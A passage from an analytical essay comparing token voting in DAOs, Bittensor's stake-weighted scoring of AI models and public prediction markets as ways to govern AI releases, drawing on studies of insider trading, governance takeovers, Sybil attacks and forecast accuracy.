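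The other two thirds could arise because voters trust the author, because they follow the running tally that Snapshot normally displays, or because authors propose only ideas they already know are popular. The first two causes would weaken any argument that relies on Condorcet's theorem, which requires voters to make independent mistakes. The advantage was smaller, at 27 to 33 points, in the largest financial DAOs, where more money is at stake.

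### Trading before the announcement

People who run votes can also profit by trading before proposals are announced. Cong and colleagues tracked the trades of "proposal managers", whose addresses have permission to manage a DAO's Snapshot page. In the month before a proposal appeared, the managers' trading volume was 59.2 percent above normal. They bought more tokens before proposals that later raised the price, but not before proposals that lowered it. Trading before the announcement earned them 9.5 percent more, relative to the market, than trading shortly afterwards.

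The biggest voters also bought beforehand, but they did so whether the price later rose or fell, and they made no significant profit, so they seem to have wanted the votes. To separate the desire for votes from the desire for profit, Cong and colleagues looked at Compound, a lending platform that gives its users deposit tokens. These tokens carry no votes, so people don't trade them to gain votes, but their value can change when the DAO makes a decision. In the six days before a proposal appeared, Compound's voters made 6.5 times as many transactions as usual in the deposit tokens the proposal would affect.

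Hanson would want insiders such as proposal managers to trade in a decision market, but they know about proposals partly because they help run the process. Employees of an AI company who traded incident contracts might likewise know that a bad safety test result was coming out on Friday, and some of them could delay it until Monday.

Cong and colleagues also find that DAOs with more unusual trading before proposals lost more of their deposits in market crashes. After the Luna cryptocurrency collapsed in 2022, these DAOs' deposits fell about 19 percent more than those of other DAOs. For the failure of the FTX exchange later that year, the paper reports a difference of 4.6 percent, but Cong and colleagues' later slides give an estimate of 0.446 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean about 36 percent. Both versions show larger losses for these DAOs, but the size of the FTX effect is unclear.

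### When a whale does damage

Concentrated token ownership might be harmless or even useful, because large holders have a reason to protect the value of their own tokens. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, model when this incentive fails to stop a large holder, or whale, from forcing through a proposal that benefits it privately and makes the platform worse for everyone else. Doing so lowers the value of the tokens the whale already owns. The whale also has to buy enough extra tokens to win the vote, which pushes up the price it pays.

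Suppose all the tokens together are worth $100 million, the proposal would destroy a fifth of that value, and the whale needs half the tokens to win. Suppose also that the extra cost of buying is $50 million times the square of the share it still needs. (The full model adds the cost of selling the tokens afterwards.)

| Whale's share at the start | Loss on its own tokens | Extra cost of buying votes | Private gain needed |
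|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| 30% | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 70% | $14 million | $0 | $14 million |

If the proposal is worth $9 million to each whale, only the one with 30 percent will force it through. The whale with 10 percent would have to buy too many votes, and the others would lose too much on their own tokens. The most dangerous holder is therefore one in the middle, with enough tokens to win cheaply but too few to suffer most of the damage.

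Han, Lee and Li tested the model on 570 DAOs, using data from 2020 to 2024. When voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated, a platform's deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less the following week. Growth was slowest at intermediate levels of concentration, as the model predicts. DAOs that gave more votes to people who locked up their tokens for longer grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week, perhaps because large holders who cannot sell bear the consequences of their votes.

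These effects look too large to be purely causal. Losing 3.9 percent a week for a year would shrink a platform to about an eighth of its size, and small differences in who controls the votes are unlikely to do that. A platform in trouble may lose its ordinary voters first, which would raise concentration just before deposits fall. Madhwal and colleagues, using a different measure of success, found no clear link between concentration and the market value of a DAO's tokens. But their test included only 28 DAOs, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

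### Close votes that paid off

One study is more favourable to token voting. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara (2025), in *Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations*, examined 26,363 proposals in 457 DAOs and compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Proposals just above and just below 50 percent should be otherwise similar, so later differences are probably due to passing. The token's return on the day of the vote was 4.7 percentage points higher when a proposal passed. This gain was 2.2 points larger with about 107 more voters, and it was also larger in DAOs with more equal ownership.

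Lo Monaco and colleagues take this as evidence that wide participation creates value. But the median proposal received four votes and unanimous support, so few proposals came close to failing, which is where the data matter most. The estimate therefore relies on curves fitted through the rest. The result was most significant with one type of curve, although it held up at 4.3 points when they used only proposals within five points of the threshold.

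If narrowly passing a proposal does raise the token's price, as estimated, then the proposals that narrowly failed would probably have raised it too, and voters were wrong to reject them by the market's standard. A decision market based on token price would have adopted them. The main finding is therefore arguably better evidence for futarchy than for voting, although the finding that participation helps does support voting.

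### Steem, 2020: buying an election

Steem was the blockchain behind Steemit, a social-media site that paid people for posts. Twenty elected "witnesses" controlled it. According to *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020), each user could vote for up to 30 candidates, and the user's whole stake counted towards each one. Someone with 30 percent of the tokens could therefore put that full stake behind each of 20 allies. Opponents could keep those allies out only by gathering a larger stake behind the same rival candidates.

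*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) recounts a fight for control of Steem, a blockchain run by 20 main "witnesses" whom token holders elect. In February 2020 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30 percent of the tokens, and the witnesses froze them. Sun then won the backing of several large exchanges, which used tokens deposited by their customers to vote in new witnesses. The two sides kept fighting over the 20 seats, and Sun eventually won.

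Many on the losing side left, copying the blockchain without Sun's stake and continuing under the name Hive. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists Hive as an example of a community splitting over control. The option to leave limits what a large token holder can gain by taking over, since the users may go elsewhere. People who disliked how a company ran an openly published AI model could similarly run their own copy, but that would not help those who objected to the model being published at all.

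### Beanstalk, 2022: borrowing the votes

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay at $1. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it had been public for a day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals, waited a day, and then borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. In that transaction, the attacker exchanged the borrowed money for voting power, approved the proposals, emptied the treasury and repaid the lenders. Cong and colleagues put the loss at about $181 million.

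For those few seconds, the attacker held more than two thirds of the votes and had almost nothing at stake. A DAO can block this attack by counting only tokens that people held before voting began. Averaging a market price over several days also blocks it, because a flash loan cannot last that long. Neither measure stops someone who takes out an ordinary loan for a week.

### Compound, 2024: winning under the rules

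A large token holder known as Humpy and a group of allies wanted Compound's DAO to put $24 million of its COMP tokens into an investment scheme the group had set up. Earlier versions failed, but Proposal 289 passed at the end of July 2024 by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000. The winning votes represented less than 7 percent of all 10 million COMP. After an outcry, Humpy agreed within days to drop the plan in return for a proposal to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

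Cong and colleagues describe this as manipulation of the vote, although the group had the tokens and the proposal won the most votes, which is how Compound makes decisions. Calling the result illegitimate requires a standard other than the voting rules, such as a duty not to vote money to yourself. Company law often has rules against such self-dealing, but most DAOs do not.

Attackers can also pay other people for their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a 2021 attempt to take over Venus, a lending platform, through a proposal that promised its supporters $29 million in tokens. Bribery is cheap in a token vote because a holder loses very little by voting the wrong way. Bribing traders would cost more, since each would want compensation for their expected losses.

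### Takeovers for a few thousand dollars

Several attackers in 2026 needed far less money. In August, one took about $8.5 million from the lending platform Term Finance after manipulating its governance, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback*. The votes cost about $951, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a summary of a news report. The attacker exploited the very low price of the tokens relative to the deposits they controlled, not a fault in the software.

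Someone spent $20,200 on the tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that was already winding down, and won a vote that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million, as White describes in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The attacker took $1.8 million before the companies that run Cosmos Hub, a connected network, halted all of it for about 24 hours and moved some of the attacker's funds into a wallet that the companies controlled.

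Antipov (2026), in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов*, reports that attackers also bought up votes in BonkDAO and stole $20 million. In September an attacker had enough tokens to meet YAM Finance's quorum alone, which put $337,000 at risk (Whale Alert, *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt*, 2026). A last-minute vote in October gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and about $1 million was moved out, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

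These cases show that the assets a DAO controls can be worth thousands of times the price of taking control of it. In Term's case, the ratio was about 9,000 to 1. The cases do not show how often takeovers happen, because news reports cover the DAOs that attackers chose, and attackers choose the weakest.

Raising the quorum makes a takeover more expensive, but it can also leave a DAO unable to decide anything. Madhwal and colleagues found 11 DAOs where the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes. Abracadabra, a project that once held more than $6 billion, approved its closure in October only on a second vote, after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Harrison (2026) notes in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that the lower quorum was worth about $26,000.

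Defenders often had to act outside the voting system. Steem's witnesses froze tokens and Neutron's neighbours stopped a network. In August the exchange Binance said it had helped to block a suspicious proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours to go (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). Each rescue depended on a small group that could override a vote, much like the gatekeepers that decision markets seem to need.

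### Delegation

Delegation is meant to raise turnout by letting busy holders lend their votes to someone who will read the proposals. It does bring idle votes into use, but it also produces the delegates with many votes that Madhwal and colleagues counted. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) attribute part of this concentration to Tally, a website where many holders choose a delegate. Tally lists delegates by voting power by default, so newcomers first see those who already have the most votes.

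Messias and Ide also used language models to infer people's priorities from their posts on 14 DAO forums. These priorities often did not match the voting records of the delegates those people had chosen. The evidence covers only people who posted and whose accounts the researchers could link to a wallet, and most forum users had posted only once or twice. Holders who never post may choose delegates with even less care, or may be content to choose a well-known one.

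There is some evidence that delegates restrain insiders. Cong and colleagues found that proposal managers made 9.7 percent from early trading where a DAO did not use delegation, and no detectable profit where it did. But these profits were concentrated in small DAOs. If larger DAOs are more likely to use delegation, size could explain much of the difference.

In a vote on an AI release, the public could at least question a delegate, which it could not do with a market price. A hospital worker who held a few tokens could delegate them to a patients' group, but the group would still have only as many votes as its supporters could afford to buy.

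### Quadratic voting and false names

Quadratic voting is meant to weaken the link between money and votes. A holder with w tokens gets √w votes, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes instead of 10,000. The influence formula that Chandra and colleagues proposed for AI agents also uses square roots, and both are vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

DAO designers have hoped that transaction fees would make this too expensive. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that they do not. Suppose it costs c tokens in fees to set up a wallet and vote with it, and the attacker leaves w tokens in each one. Every wallet uses up w + c tokens and casts √w votes, so the attacker gets

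√w / (w + c)

votes per token spent. This is highest when w = c, where it equals 1/(2√c). An attacker with a tokens can therefore cast about a/(2√c) votes.

Under quadratic voting with a fee of one token per wallet, someone with 10,000 tokens can put one token in each of 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes, while an honest holder with the same amount casts 100. Doubling the budget doubles the attacker's votes to 10,000 but raises the honest holder's only to 141. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes. The attacker's power still grows in proportion to money, which quadratic voting was supposed to prevent, and the penalty on large balances affects only people who don't split their tokens. Bennett and colleagues prove that when the fee per wallet is fixed, every voting rule based only on wallet balances has this problem, however steeply the rule discounts large balances.

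They then replayed 50 real votes from five large DAOs as if each had used quadratic voting. At Uniswap, matching all the votes cast would cost an average of $302.6 million under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting it would cost $74,900 if the tokens were split among many wallets, but the same sum in one wallet would provide only 0.38 percent of the votes needed. The quadratic voting figures are estimates, because the DAOs had not used that system in those votes. Other holders might notice thousands of new wallets and turn out to vote, or split their own tokens too. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about 2.5 percent of $302.6 million.

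Cong and colleagues found no detectable insider profits under quadratic voting, but only about 36 of the proposals they studied (1.2 percent) used it, and their test did not involve anyone trying to cheat.

The obvious fix is to check that each voter is a different person. Some systems scan people's bodies and others rely on members vouching for one another, but Bennett and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy verified identities. If each identity cost $50, 10,000 would cost $500,000, which is not much for a launch partner with $30 million to gain. Bennett and colleagues suggest combining rules, for example by requiring a proposal to win both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote, so that an attacker with false names would still have to spend heavily on tokens. The combined rule keeps attackers out by letting wealthy token holders veto proposals.

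An operator with a reliable list of separate people could more simply give each of them one vote. The case for letting them spend money as well would then depend on the value of knowing how strongly they feel.

### Would a few good traders be enough?

Supporters of futarchy can accept nearly all of this evidence and argue that it counts against voting. If a proposal would cut the value of a token by 10 percent, someone with $1,000 of tokens stands to lose $100. But if their vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, reading the proposal carefully is worth only a cent to them. In a decision market, the same person could sell $1,000 of tokens at a price they knew to be 10 percent too high and expect to gain $100 if the proposal passed. On this view, a market does not need high turnout, as long as a few people who understand the question can make money by correcting the price.

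Paying for accurate forecasts is a good answer to voter apathy. Uninformed token holders who don't trade don't harm a market, and in MetaDAO's markets a few dozen traders have been enough to reject some bad deals.

A decision market is a weaker defence against capture. Suppose Term Finance had used one based on its token price, and its tokens were worth $100,000 in total. The attacker could no longer win with $951, because holders could sell their tokens when the attacker pushed up the price. But the attacker could offer to buy every token at double its value, for $200,000, and still make more than $8 million. Even if holders knew the proposal was a theft, they could not stop it by selling, since they would soon have no tokens left. Outsiders betting against the token would need enough money to outlast someone with $8.5 million to gain.

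Markets and votes also place conflicting requirements on the same token. In Han, Lee and Li's model, a DAO is safer when its tokens are hard to buy, because a large holder then has to pay more for control. But traders who want to correct a price need contracts that are easy to buy and sell. If a DAO made trading easier in order to attract well-informed people, it would make takeovers cheaper in any decision it still settled by vote, such as who may change the market's rules.

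The deposits at Term belonged to its users, who did not need to own any governance tokens. A market based on the token's price might not have reflected their losses, just as Ranger's did not reflect those of its unpaid staff. If the attacker had offered to share the $8.5 million with token holders, well-informed traders might have correctly predicted that the theft would raise the token's price, and approved it. In a release decision, contracts on serious incidents would avoid that problem. However, the few traders who understood the risk would still need enough money to resist a launch partner, and the refund rule would give them little reason to spend it.

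## Bittensor, a network where stake decides how AI models are scored

Most DAOs use token votes to manage money and software. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO, also uses stake to judge how good an AI model's work is. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 subnets in March 2026. Each is a marketplace for one kind of AI work, such as writing text, generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Together they received about $1.2 million of newly created tokens a day.

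Bittensor's scores determine who gets paid, but AI companies don't have to consult them before releasing a model. The scores are still the closest running example of stake-weighted judgement applied to AI. They also cover questions that prediction markets handle badly, where no later event shows who was right.

### Who does what

Until October 2026, every subnet divided its new tokens in the same way.

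| Role | Work | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | Sets the task and the method for scoring it | 18% |
| Miners | Run AI models that perform the task | 41% |
| Validators and delegators | Validators score the miners' work, and delegators lend them stake | 41% |

A delegator's income depends on the validator they choose. Someone who supplies a tenth of a validator's stake and pays a 10 percent commission receives 9 percent of what that validator earns. Delegators can move their stake if they stop trusting a validator's judgement or if another validator pays better.

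### How scores become pay

Bittensor relies on validators' opinions because no proof exists that an answer to an open question is good. A network that rents out storage, by contrast, can use a mathematical proof to check that a computer still holds a file. Relying on opinions creates an opportunity for fraud, because a validator who secretly owns a miner can give it top marks.

Bittensor's defence is a scoring algorithm called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, which is a stake-weighted median, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Suppose three validators are scoring two models, A and B.

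| | Stake | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest validator | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second validator | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third validator | 15% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Validators holding only 15 percent of the stake give A a score of 0.9, and those holding 40 percent give it 0.8 or more. The highest score backed by at least half the stake is 0.2, which comes from the validator with the most stake. The algorithm therefore cuts the other two scores to 0.2, and A receives 0.2. A simple average of the three original scores would have given it 0.63.

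The largest validator's score of 0.8 for B has enough support, so the algorithm doesn't cut any of B's scores. It never raises low scores, so B gets the stake-weighted average, 0.545. Miners share their reward in proportion to these results, which gives A 27 percent and B 73 percent.

If the two smaller validators owned A and inflated its score, the algorithm stopped them. But it would have produced the same result if A was the better model and the largest validator was careless or owned B, and then the worse model would have earned almost three times as much as the better one.

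The same scores also determine validators' pay. The formulas in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* give each validator a "bond" with the miners it rates highly, which entitles it to a share of those miners' success. A subnet can also penalise validators for scores above the median. Under the heaviest penalty, and once the bonds have settled, the largest validator in the example has 60 percent of the stake and receives 81 percent of the validators' reward. The second receives 13 percent and the third 6 percent. If the second validator submitted the largest one's scores instead of its own, its share would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

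Bittensor tries to make copying harder by letting validators submit encrypted scores that nobody can read until later. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) mentions this encryption. The encryption stops a validator from reading the current scores, but the validator can still guess them from the largest validator's previous scores.

Yuma Consensus therefore pays for agreement with large stakeholders, which rewards accuracy only if those stakeholders are accurate. The peer-prediction schemes discussed earlier have the same weakness, but here agreement is also weighted by stake. In a market of Kelly bettors, money moves to those whose forecasts turn out to be right. In Yuma Consensus, if all three validators kept their rewards as stake, the largest one's share would keep growing even though no event had shown that its scores were good.

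Bittensor's developers state this assumption openly, promising protection only "when majority stake is honest". They tested the algorithm in simulations of 512 participants, in which an honest group with 60 percent of the stake faced a dishonest group that always praised its own miners. When validators on the same side gave identical scores, the honest group kept its share of the stake as long as it produced 60 percent of the useful work. When scores varied by 40 percent around their average, it had to produce 73 percent. The protection is weaker where honest people disagree more, and they would probably disagree more about whether a model should refuse a medical question than about whether it solved an equation.

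A subnet owner can reduce the problem by choosing a task with checkable answers. If every validator has to run the same test, honest validators will agree because they get the same result. The release decision has no such test. Suppose validators had to score how safe the model was, and a launch partner controlled 60 percent of the stake. The partner's score would cap every other score, and a validator who knew about the hospital generators would earn more by agreeing with the partner than by using that knowledge.

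### Two years of rewards

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake, which is enough to control the scores. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

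The 90 percent figure is high partly because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who do not need a large stake to do their job. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held a median of 66 percent. A validator's stake can also include money from many delegators, so these figures measure control over scoring better than ownership of tokens. Even so, the concentration is at least comparable to what researchers have found in token-governed organisations.

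Lui and Sun then measured how closely rewards followed stake and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. The link between stake and validators' rewards is unsurprising, because stake is part of the formula for their pay. The result for miners would be more damaging, but it depends on a poor measure of performance.

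That measure is called "trust", and Bittensor calculates it by dividing a miner's score after clipping by its score before. In the example, model A's trust is 0.2 divided by 0.455, or 0.44, because the largest validator disagreed with the other two. Model B's trust is 1, but a model that every validator considered nearly worthless and scored at 0.01 would also have a trust of 1. Trust measures how much validators agreed about a miner, so its correlation with reward could be low even if Bittensor always paid the best models the most.

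The link between miners' stake and their rewards is also hard to interpret. The formula for a miner's pay does not include the miner's own stake. Successful miners may keep more of the tokens they earn, in which case high rewards would cause high stakes. Independent evaluators could test the claim about quality properly by grading a sample of miners' answers without knowing who produced them, then comparing the grades with the rewards.

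Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and might benefit from an unflattering account of a larger rival. This matters little for the concentration figures, which anyone can check against public blockchain data, but it is a reason to be more careful with the claim about quality.

One of their remedies is to tie miners' pay more closely to trust, but this would increase the reward for pleasing the largest validators. Another is to cap the stake counted from each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. But those calculations used existing wallets, and a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets.

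### Letting token buyers direct the rewards

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on the division. Under the new system, called Dynamic TAO, each subnet has its own token, and people who think a subnet deserves more support can buy its token with TAO. At first, a subnet's share of the rewards was its token price divided by the sum of all the subnets' token prices. Yuma Consensus continued to divide the rewards within each subnet.

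People buy a subnet's tokens from an automated pool. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so the price is 0.1 TAO. The software keeps the product of the two amounts constant, at 10 million. If someone deposits 100 TAO, the pool holds 1,100 TAO and 9,091 tokens, and the price rises to 0.121. If the other subnets' prices add up to 0.9, this subnet's share of the rewards rises from 10 to 11.9 percent. In a pool ten times as large, the same deposit would raise the price by only 2 percent.

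Dynamic TAO opened the decision to anyone with TAO and gave subnets a reason to find paying customers who would impress investors. It resembles a prediction market, but a subnet token never pays out based on whether the subnet's AI was good. Buyers profit if the token's price rises or the subnet keeps receiving rewards. As Maymin points out, those rewards create a feedback loop because subnets that attract more money receive more new tokens.

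Maymin's own measurements suggest that the design of the pools explains much of the movement in prices. Over 13 months, tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by an average of 1 percent a day on paper. The same reward moves the price further in a small pool, so halving the rewards should roughly halve this advantage. When Bittensor halved its output of new TAO in December 2025, the advantage fell from 1.17 to 0.51 percent a day. Bittensor had also changed its reward rule a few weeks earlier, which may have contributed. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.)

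That earlier change, in November 2025, made rewards depend on how much TAO had recently flowed into or out of each subnet. The aim was to direct money to useful AI work and to stop subnets from earning rewards on an old high price while their supporters left. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* describes how subnets adapted. Some of the largest spent most or all of their revenue on buying their own tokens, which counted as an inflow. Others destroyed the tokens meant for their miners, because miners who sell their pay cause an outflow, so a subnet could earn more by not paying them. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of their miners' rewards.

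In July 2026 Bittensor went back to using prices, averaged over time, and added a penalty for destroying miners' rewards. Later that month it sharply cut payments to subnets whose price fell below a level set by the market. An October change, recorded in Bittensor's *Releases*, lets owners choose how to split their subnet's tokens, as long as miners get at least a third.

On 11 November, the same list included an optional replacement for Yuma Consensus called Null Consensus, in which the validator with the most stake sets the miners' rewards. A subnet that adopted it would no longer combine its validators' opinions about miners. In the earlier example, model A's share would fall from 27 to 20 percent, the score that the largest validator gave it.

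Newer figures suggest that few people direct the rewards. Gaspar reports that on 1 May 2026, holders had put 21 percent of all TAO into particular subnets and about half into a general pool called root, whose holders do not have to pick a subnet. Only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders in a week, and in over a third of all subnets the 20 largest holders accounted for much of the trading. Flowsniper Research reported in June that one validator had "won" 52 percent of subnets and that four had won 91 percent between them. If winning means controlling the most stake, the largest validator's opinion would often prevail, as it does in the example.

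Paying customers could be an outside check on the network, since they lose money if the AI is useless. Gaspar reports that several subnets now earn more than $1 million a year. That is a sign of demand, but Bittensor hands out more than $1 million in new tokens every day.

### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI best showed that Bittensor's rewards can organise serious technical work. It ran three of the network's 15 most valuable subnets. On one of them, more than 70 independent contributors used ordinary hardware to train a language model with 72 billion parameters. Unchained calls this the largest decentralized training run of its kind.

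On 9 April 2026, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie", as quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people, known as the Triumvirate, jointly held the keys to change the network's software, but Dare said that the co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off rewards to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels and selling large amounts of tokens to pressure the company.

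TAO fell 15 percent within two hours. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices dropped by as much as 40 percent. People who had bought those tokens because they correctly thought Covenant could train a good model still lost money.

Steeves's first public replies did not address the accusations. Gaspar later wrote that Steeves had "dispelled" many of them, without saying which ones or how, and that Steeves had in turn accused Dare of using the training run's success to raise money. Gaspar founded a company that sells data about Bittensor's subnets and gains from interest in the network. He also reported that AI wrote Dare's entire statement, which is irrelevant to whether Steeves cut off the rewards.

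Bittensor had already conceded part of the charge. In a roadmap published before the quarrel, it called its governance a "centralized model", run by developers whom the Opentensor Foundation appointed. It was still unclear whether one of those developers controlled the rest. A website called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, published what it described as whistleblowers' documents and blockchain evidence. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other keyholders had signed within minutes. The sources were anonymous and the timing helped Covenant, so the number needs independent confirmation. Blockchain records could show whether Covenant's rewards stopped, but not whether Steeves meant to punish Covenant.

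Even on the most charitable account, token buyers had less power than Dynamic TAO seemed to give them. They could choose which subnets to support, but the keyholders could change how much that support was worth, and repeatedly did.

Steeves responded to Covenant's exit by making owners commit their tokens for longer. People who lock up a subnet's tokens build up "conviction", which grows with the amount locked and how long it stays locked. Since July 2026, whoever has the most conviction in a subnet more than a year old can take over as owner if they pass a threshold, which Bittensor raised to 18 percent in August. At the rates Arbos gives, a challenger who locked up 30 percent of the eligible tokens would reach that level in about six weeks. This system protects investors from an owner who sells their tokens and leaves, but it also lets a rich enough buyer acquire the right to decide what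 a subnet's miners do and how validators score them.

### The promise of decentralized governance

Steeves had promised decentralized governance before the end of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that in May, after Covenant left, Steeves (known online as "Const") brought the date forward to the summer. A June draft of Bittensor's documentation gave 24 June as the day the system went live. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, still described it as undeployed, and the list of upgrades from 11 November did not include its launch.

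According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the holders of three foundation keys still authorise every change to the network's rules, and there is no voting on the blockchain. Large validators used to vote in a senate, but developers removed it from the software before its replacement was ready.

Under the plan, a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to as many as 32 reviewers, 16 chosen for having the most stake and 16 for owning the subnets with the highest token prices. The network would average both measures over time, which should prevent anyone from using a short-term loan to gain a seat.

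A proposal would take effect automatically after one or two days unless at least 51 percent of reviewers voted against it. If that means 51 percent of all 32 reviewers, 17 of them would have to notice a problem and object within two days to block a proposal. Until the reviewer seats are filled, the review stage adds no check on the Triumvirate.

A full launch would spread power among more people and could give subnet owners like Covenant a say in changes that affect them. But every reviewer would get their seat through stake or a token price. No seats would be reserved for validators whose scores had proved accurate, for miners, or for the people who use the models. A hospital that objected to how a subnet's model answered medical questions would have to spend money to gain a seat or persuade someone who already had one.

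## Public prediction markets and AI forecasters: who takes part and how accurate they are

Contracts on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, pay out according to real events, so researchers can compare millions of trades with what happened. They cannot check the scores that Bittensor's validators give against later events in this way. The trading records from Polymarket and Kalshi are the best available test of the claims that markets are open to everyone and that their prices are accurate.

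Little of the trading concerns public decisions. Asterisk (2026) estimates that sports account for about 90 percent of the money traded on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80 percent on Polymarket.

### Who trades

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf analyse election trades on Kalshi in the month before the November 2024 US election, using data that Kalshi supplied. About 86 percent of the traders were men, and they accounted for 97 percent of the money. Half of the traders were under 30.

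| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

A great many people could bet on Kalshi, but one trader in 500 did most of the trading. Seven in ten traders made ten or fewer trades, and together they accounted for 2 percent of the money.

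Critics had warned that such an unrepresentative group would distort the price, because young men would bet on the candidate they liked. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, yet the heaviest traders put 64 percent of theirs on Donald Trump. Among people with more than 100 trades, the side they took had no relation to the politics of their home area, though an area's vote is only a rough guide to one resident's politics. People who traded once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris and lost more than half of it.

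So the traders who mattered seem to have bet on the outcome they expected, whether or not they wanted it. That is good for accuracy, but it also means the price was almost no evidence of what the traders wanted, let alone what the other voters wanted.

### How accurate the prices are

Crane and Strumpf score forecasts by squared error, where lower is better. Over the last month of the presidential race, Kalshi scored 0.185 and Polymarket 0.166, while three well-known poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

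These scores describe a single event, so they are not decisive. Kalshi's average price gave Trump about a 57 percent chance, and the models gave about 50 percent. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.325 and a model at 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the ranking would have reversed. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven of the closest states, but those states tend to swing together, so they add much less evidence than seven separate elections would.

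The exception was a set of 24 races for the House of Representatives, where people traded only $236,000 in total over six days. The FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241. This case is more relevant to AI because a market on one AI model's chance of causing a hospital shutdown might attract just as little money.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) ran a broader test in *Makers and Takers*, using 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But long shots were much too expensive, and people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines the same problem on Polymarket and finds that experienced traders lost money on long shots too.

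Both contracts in the release example cost less than 10 cents. If they were overpriced to the same degree, prices of 9 and 4 cents would correspond to true chances of at most about 3.6 and 1.6 percent, and the added risk would be 2 points instead of 5. A true gap of 3 points could appear as a price gap of 7.5 cents and stop a release that the company's 6-cent limit was meant to allow. Under the theory of cautious traders discussed earlier, rare risks would instead look too small. An operator could correct for a known bias, but Bürgi and colleagues measured this one in the last ten days of trading, and it may be different in a year-long contract.

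More money doesn't reliably make prediction markets more accurate. Asterisk's article examines 5,703 settled markets on questions its author considers useful, and finds that heavier trading went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets. Kalshi's early Covid-19 markets attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price in one of them implied a 3 percent chance that German cases would exceed a level they then exceeded. Markets about AI have drawn about $25 million, but many ask which company's model will top a popularity ranking that week. The author doubts that anyone choosing an AI regulation could learn much from these markets.

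### Where the profits go

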